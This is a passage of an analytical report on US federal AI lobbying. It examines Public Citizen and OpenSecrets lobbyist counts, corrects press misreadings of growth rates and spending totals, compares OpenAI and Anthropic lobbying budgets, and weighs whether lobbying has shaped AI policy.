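For 2023, Public Citizen sorted clients into 17 industries that it defined itself, including advocacy, education and labor. For 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady used the Global Industry Classification Standard, which classifies companies, and their industry breakdown leaves out nonprofits, universities and unions. The standard places Meta and Google under media and has separate groups for chipmakers, banks and insurers. The doubling from 99 to 200 therefore does not measure growth in technology clients, and the small rise in finance does not show that banks lost interest. Defense may have grown less than the figures suggest, since the 2025 count also includes software companies that sell to the military.

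Even if all 200 software clients were new, about 500 of the roughly 700 clients added to Tanglis and O'Grady's count since 2022 came from other sectors.

Tanglis and O'Grady report that software and services companies had 1,448 lobbyists, or 30% of all AI lobbyists, and Public Citizen's press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, repeats the percentage. The 1,448 are lobbyist-client relationships, and they make up 24% of the 6,110 that Tanglis and O'Grady found and 29% of the 5,016 on behalf of business. A 30% share would require a total of between about 4,750 and 4,900, so they probably excluded non-business clients and some business clients that they could not classify.

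The business share fell slightly because lobbying relationships on behalf of unions, universities and advocacy groups roughly doubled, from about 500 in 2023 to 1,094 in 2025, while those on behalf of businesses rose by about 73%. Adding data centers to the 2025 search probably brought in mostly businesses, so it is unlikely to explain the faster growth among the other groups.

Data centers also brought electric utilities into AI lobbying. Public Citizen found only eight clients in utilities and natural resources lobbying on AI in 2023. By 2025 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, had 38 lobbyists working on AI, more than Anduril or Nvidia.

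### Numbers and resources

TIME's *There's an AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington* (2024) reported that large technology companies dominated AI lobbying in resources and influence, but more than four-fifths of the clients Public Citizen counted came from other industries.

TIME's evidence was total lobbying spending and interviews with six people. The spending figures are weak evidence because they cover lobbying on every issue, not just AI. None of the ten biggest spenders in Izaguirre's list for early 2023 was a technology company, and four of them lobbied on AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would appear to have dominated AI lobbying if total spending were the only measure.

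In interviews, one congressional staffer said that technology companies could afford more experienced lobbyists, who understood the technical details better and knew more people in Congress. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, estimated that large technology companies spent five to ten times as much as civil society and academia. Chaudhry's side had an interest in saying so, but IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, also said that his company had outmaneuvered the AI safety groups.

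This advantage comes from a few large companies more than from the technology industry as a whole. Intuit, Microsoft and Adobe had 155 lobbyists between them in 2023. If Public Citizen classed all three as technology companies, the other 96 technology clients averaged 5.7 lobbyists each, compared with 5.8 for clients in other industries.

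## How the press reported the figures, and what was spent

Most people who know OpenSecrets' count learned of it from a news story. Some stories mistook the count for a sum of money, and one that others copied got the growth rate badly wrong. There is better evidence of what was spent, but it covers only part of the spending or only a few companies.

### How the figures spread

CNBC published OpenSecrets' first full-year count for 2023 on February 2, 2024, and other outlets, including Tech Newsday and Gizmodo, soon rewrote the story. TIME published the exact count that spring, along with its own interviews. In the print version of TIME's story, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, Henshall (2024) described the increase from 158 to 451 organizations as a tripling, rounding up from 2.85 times, but also reported that the amount spent on AI lobbying is unknown. AP used OpenSecrets'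 figures in September 2024.

TechCrunch reported OpenSecrets' data twice, first for the first half of 2024 and then, in January 2025, for the full year. *AI Lobby Expands* repeated the first story, and smaller sites repeated the second. Their readers were three steps from the lobbying reports, because they were reading rewrites of TechCrunch's stories about OpenSecrets' counts.

### Three errors

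Gizmodo's *The AI Industry Has a Not So Secret Weapon* reported that AI lobbying had risen 185%, which it said put "a cold hard number to the amount of cash" Silicon Valley would spend. The 185% is the rise in the number of organizations, from 158 to 451. An organization could join the count without spending a dollar more than the year before. Most of the organizations were also outside the technology industry. (Gizmodo wrote that filers provide their disclosures to OpenSecrets, but they file them with Congress.)

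Tech Newsday, drawing on the same coverage, reported that lobbying "on issues including technology and AI" cost more than $957 million in 2023. That sum is what the organizations that lobbied on AI spent on lobbying in total, across all issues, such as taxes and drug prices. It averages about $2.1 million per organization, and the American Medical Association alone would account for $21.2 million of it. Tech Newsday's sentence is technically true because it says "including," but most readers would assume that technology and AI were the main subjects. If they had been, AI and technology lobbying in 2023 would have equaled 18% of the $5.3 billion that Bloomberg Government gives for all federal lobbying in 2025.

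The most copied error was TechCrunch's description of the rise from 458 organizations in 2023 to 648 in 2024 as a 141% increase. The 2024 figure is 141% of the 2023 figure, which is an increase of 41%.

Mr. Branding's *Why Are AI Giants Betting Big on Washington* (2025), a post on a marketing blog, repeated the 141% within three days. Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) repeated both TechCrunch's mistake and Gizmodo's, saying in its summary that AI companies increased their lobbying spending by 141%. Neither 141% nor 41% is a change in spending. The same article gives the combined lobbying budgets of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as $610,000 in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024, a rise of 344%.

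### What lobbying firms earned

Lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue, so no one can add up what organizations spend on AI lobbying. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Its reporters searched lobbying reports for more than 30 terms, including "AI," "chatbot," "GPU" and "smart glasses," and added up the income on every matching report from a lobbying firm. The estimate is partial because it leaves out the reports that organizations file on their own lobbyists.

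This makes the estimate too high in one way and too low in another. If a client paid a firm $50,000 for work on taxes, trade and AI, the whole $50,000 counts. But spending on in-house lobbyists does not count. The invented hospital group, with $400,000 of in-house lobbying and two outside firms at $50,000 each, would add $100,000 to Bloomberg Government's estimate and $500,000 to a total like the $957 million.

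The method can miss much of what a company spends on AI lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, but only $490,000 of that went to outside firms, according to Oprysko. The method would therefore miss more than two-thirds of the lobbying budget of a company that does little besides AI. Microsoft spent almost $2.4 million on lobbying that quarter, including more than $772,000 paid to outside firms for lobbying on a range of AI-related issues. The rest includes an unknown amount of AI work.

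Lobbying reports don't include everything companies pay lobbying firms. For example, the defense company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to present its AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private.

The estimate is more useful for following a trend. Lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI-related work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it since the start of 2023. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 to 2022, roughly what the firms earned in 2025 alone.

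Readers can't simply extend this series into 2026. Oprysko reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. That is more than the $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, which the March article called a record. The two articles probably used different searches or different versions of the data, so the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million does not measure growth.

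By May 2026, press coverage had simplified the estimate. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) stated that AI lobbying "hit a record $130 million" in 2025. A reader could easily take that figure for everything organizations spent on the subject.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

For companies that do little besides AI, total lobbying spending is a fair guide to what they spend on AI lobbying.

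| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $3.13 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Part of a $7.5 million total with Anthropic and Nvidia | $2.1 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Tech Edition. Anthropic's own reports, listed on the lobbying-data site LegiList, add up to the same $720,000 for 2024 and are the source of its figures for 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's 2025 total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026), and its figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in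 Washington* (2026) gives both companies' second-quarter figures. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives matching half-year totals of $2.22 million and $3.53 million.

Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation and What They Actually Want*, published by the public relations trade site Everything-PR. The three companies' combined total of $7.5 million is from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Subtracting the other two companies' figures from it would not give a reliable figure for OpenAI, because POGO's totals are higher than other sources'. POGO reports a 23% rise over the second quarter, which implies a total of about $6.1 million for that quarter, while Stan's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies'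 own.

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic's lobbying spending in 2023 as $210,000, but OpenSecrets had reported that amount for the first nine months alone, so $280,000 is more plausible for the year. For 2025, the newspaper gives $1.18 million for the third quarter and $1.1 million for the fourth, while Anthropic's own reports give $1.01 million and $840,000. The newspaper may have counted fees to outside firms twice.

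PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. The $1.8 million figure is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' later report that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. It is close to OpenAI's total for all of 2024, so it may be for that year instead.

The trend is the same despite these disagreements. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that its second-quarter lobbying focused on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

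Both companies still spend far less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than four times their combined total, and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. Its subheading gives the period as April to June, but the daily average in the title matches the total only over six months. These sums cover lobbying on all issues.

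### Does more lobbying mean control of policy?

Several writers have taken the growth in lobbying as evidence that the industry controls AI policy. In the AP story that ABC News carried, lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign successful, noting that no bill to regulate AI had moved forward. Academics told AP that members of Congress listen more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared academia's position to that of someone explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Henshall also points to the large companies' more experienced lobbyists.

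Tanglis and O'Grady go further and conclude that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." They found that 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were companies or business groups, including all of the top 30. They also cite years of polls in which the public wanted AI regulated, but Congress had passed no meaningful regulation by early 2026.

The AI industry also tries to influence policy through political contributions, which a count of lobbying reports would not include. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

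The argument is weakest where it links lobbying to results. Lobbying grew and Congress passed little, but Congress might have passed little anyway. OpenSecrets' count can't show whether lobbying made a difference because it records neither positions nor results. Some lobbyists also wanted Congress to act. Microsoft, for instance, backed the CREATE AI Act, which never reached a floor vote.

A better test came in 2025, when Congress considered a ban on state AI rules that much of the industry wanted. The ban failed twice in five months, according to Quartz, although Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. An industry that controlled Congress would presumably have won at least once. Republican Senator Josh Hawley saw the year differently, telling Quartz that the companies were repeating what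 they had done with social media and would "flood the zone." The failures are good evidence that the industry does not control Congress, but much weaker evidence against its influence over the White House, because President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules in December.

Lobbying budgets can also grow because a company is in trouble, so higher spending does not necessarily mean growing influence. Oprysko reports that the Trump administration moved to designate Anthropic a national security threat and then effectively killed its latest product update. Anthropic hired three more outside firms in the first half of 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump.

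Lobbying firms also had clients on the other side. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection from AI companies, paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government compares with Nvidia's spending. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. The recording association's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said that the administration's position on its issues had evolved greatly between May and December 2025. Glazier has a reason to claim results, as do the industry lobbyists who told AP that their campaign had worked.

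POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

Lobbyists say much of their work is passing on information. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told AP that educating members of Congress was "the primary thing that we do." Tony Samp, who heads the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper, told Bloomberg Government that organizations also "want to be in the know about what is happening in Washington." OpenSecrets' count can include clients who mainly want to keep up with policy.

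Educating legislators is also a way of persuading them. Varun Krovi, then a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told AP that education was "incredibly powerful" because it lets a lobbyist build trust without asking anyone to support or oppose a bill. AP reported that most AI lobbyists mainly wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need to copy the European Union's rules. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who focuses on AI, said he had not heard anyone "sticking up for the EU yet."
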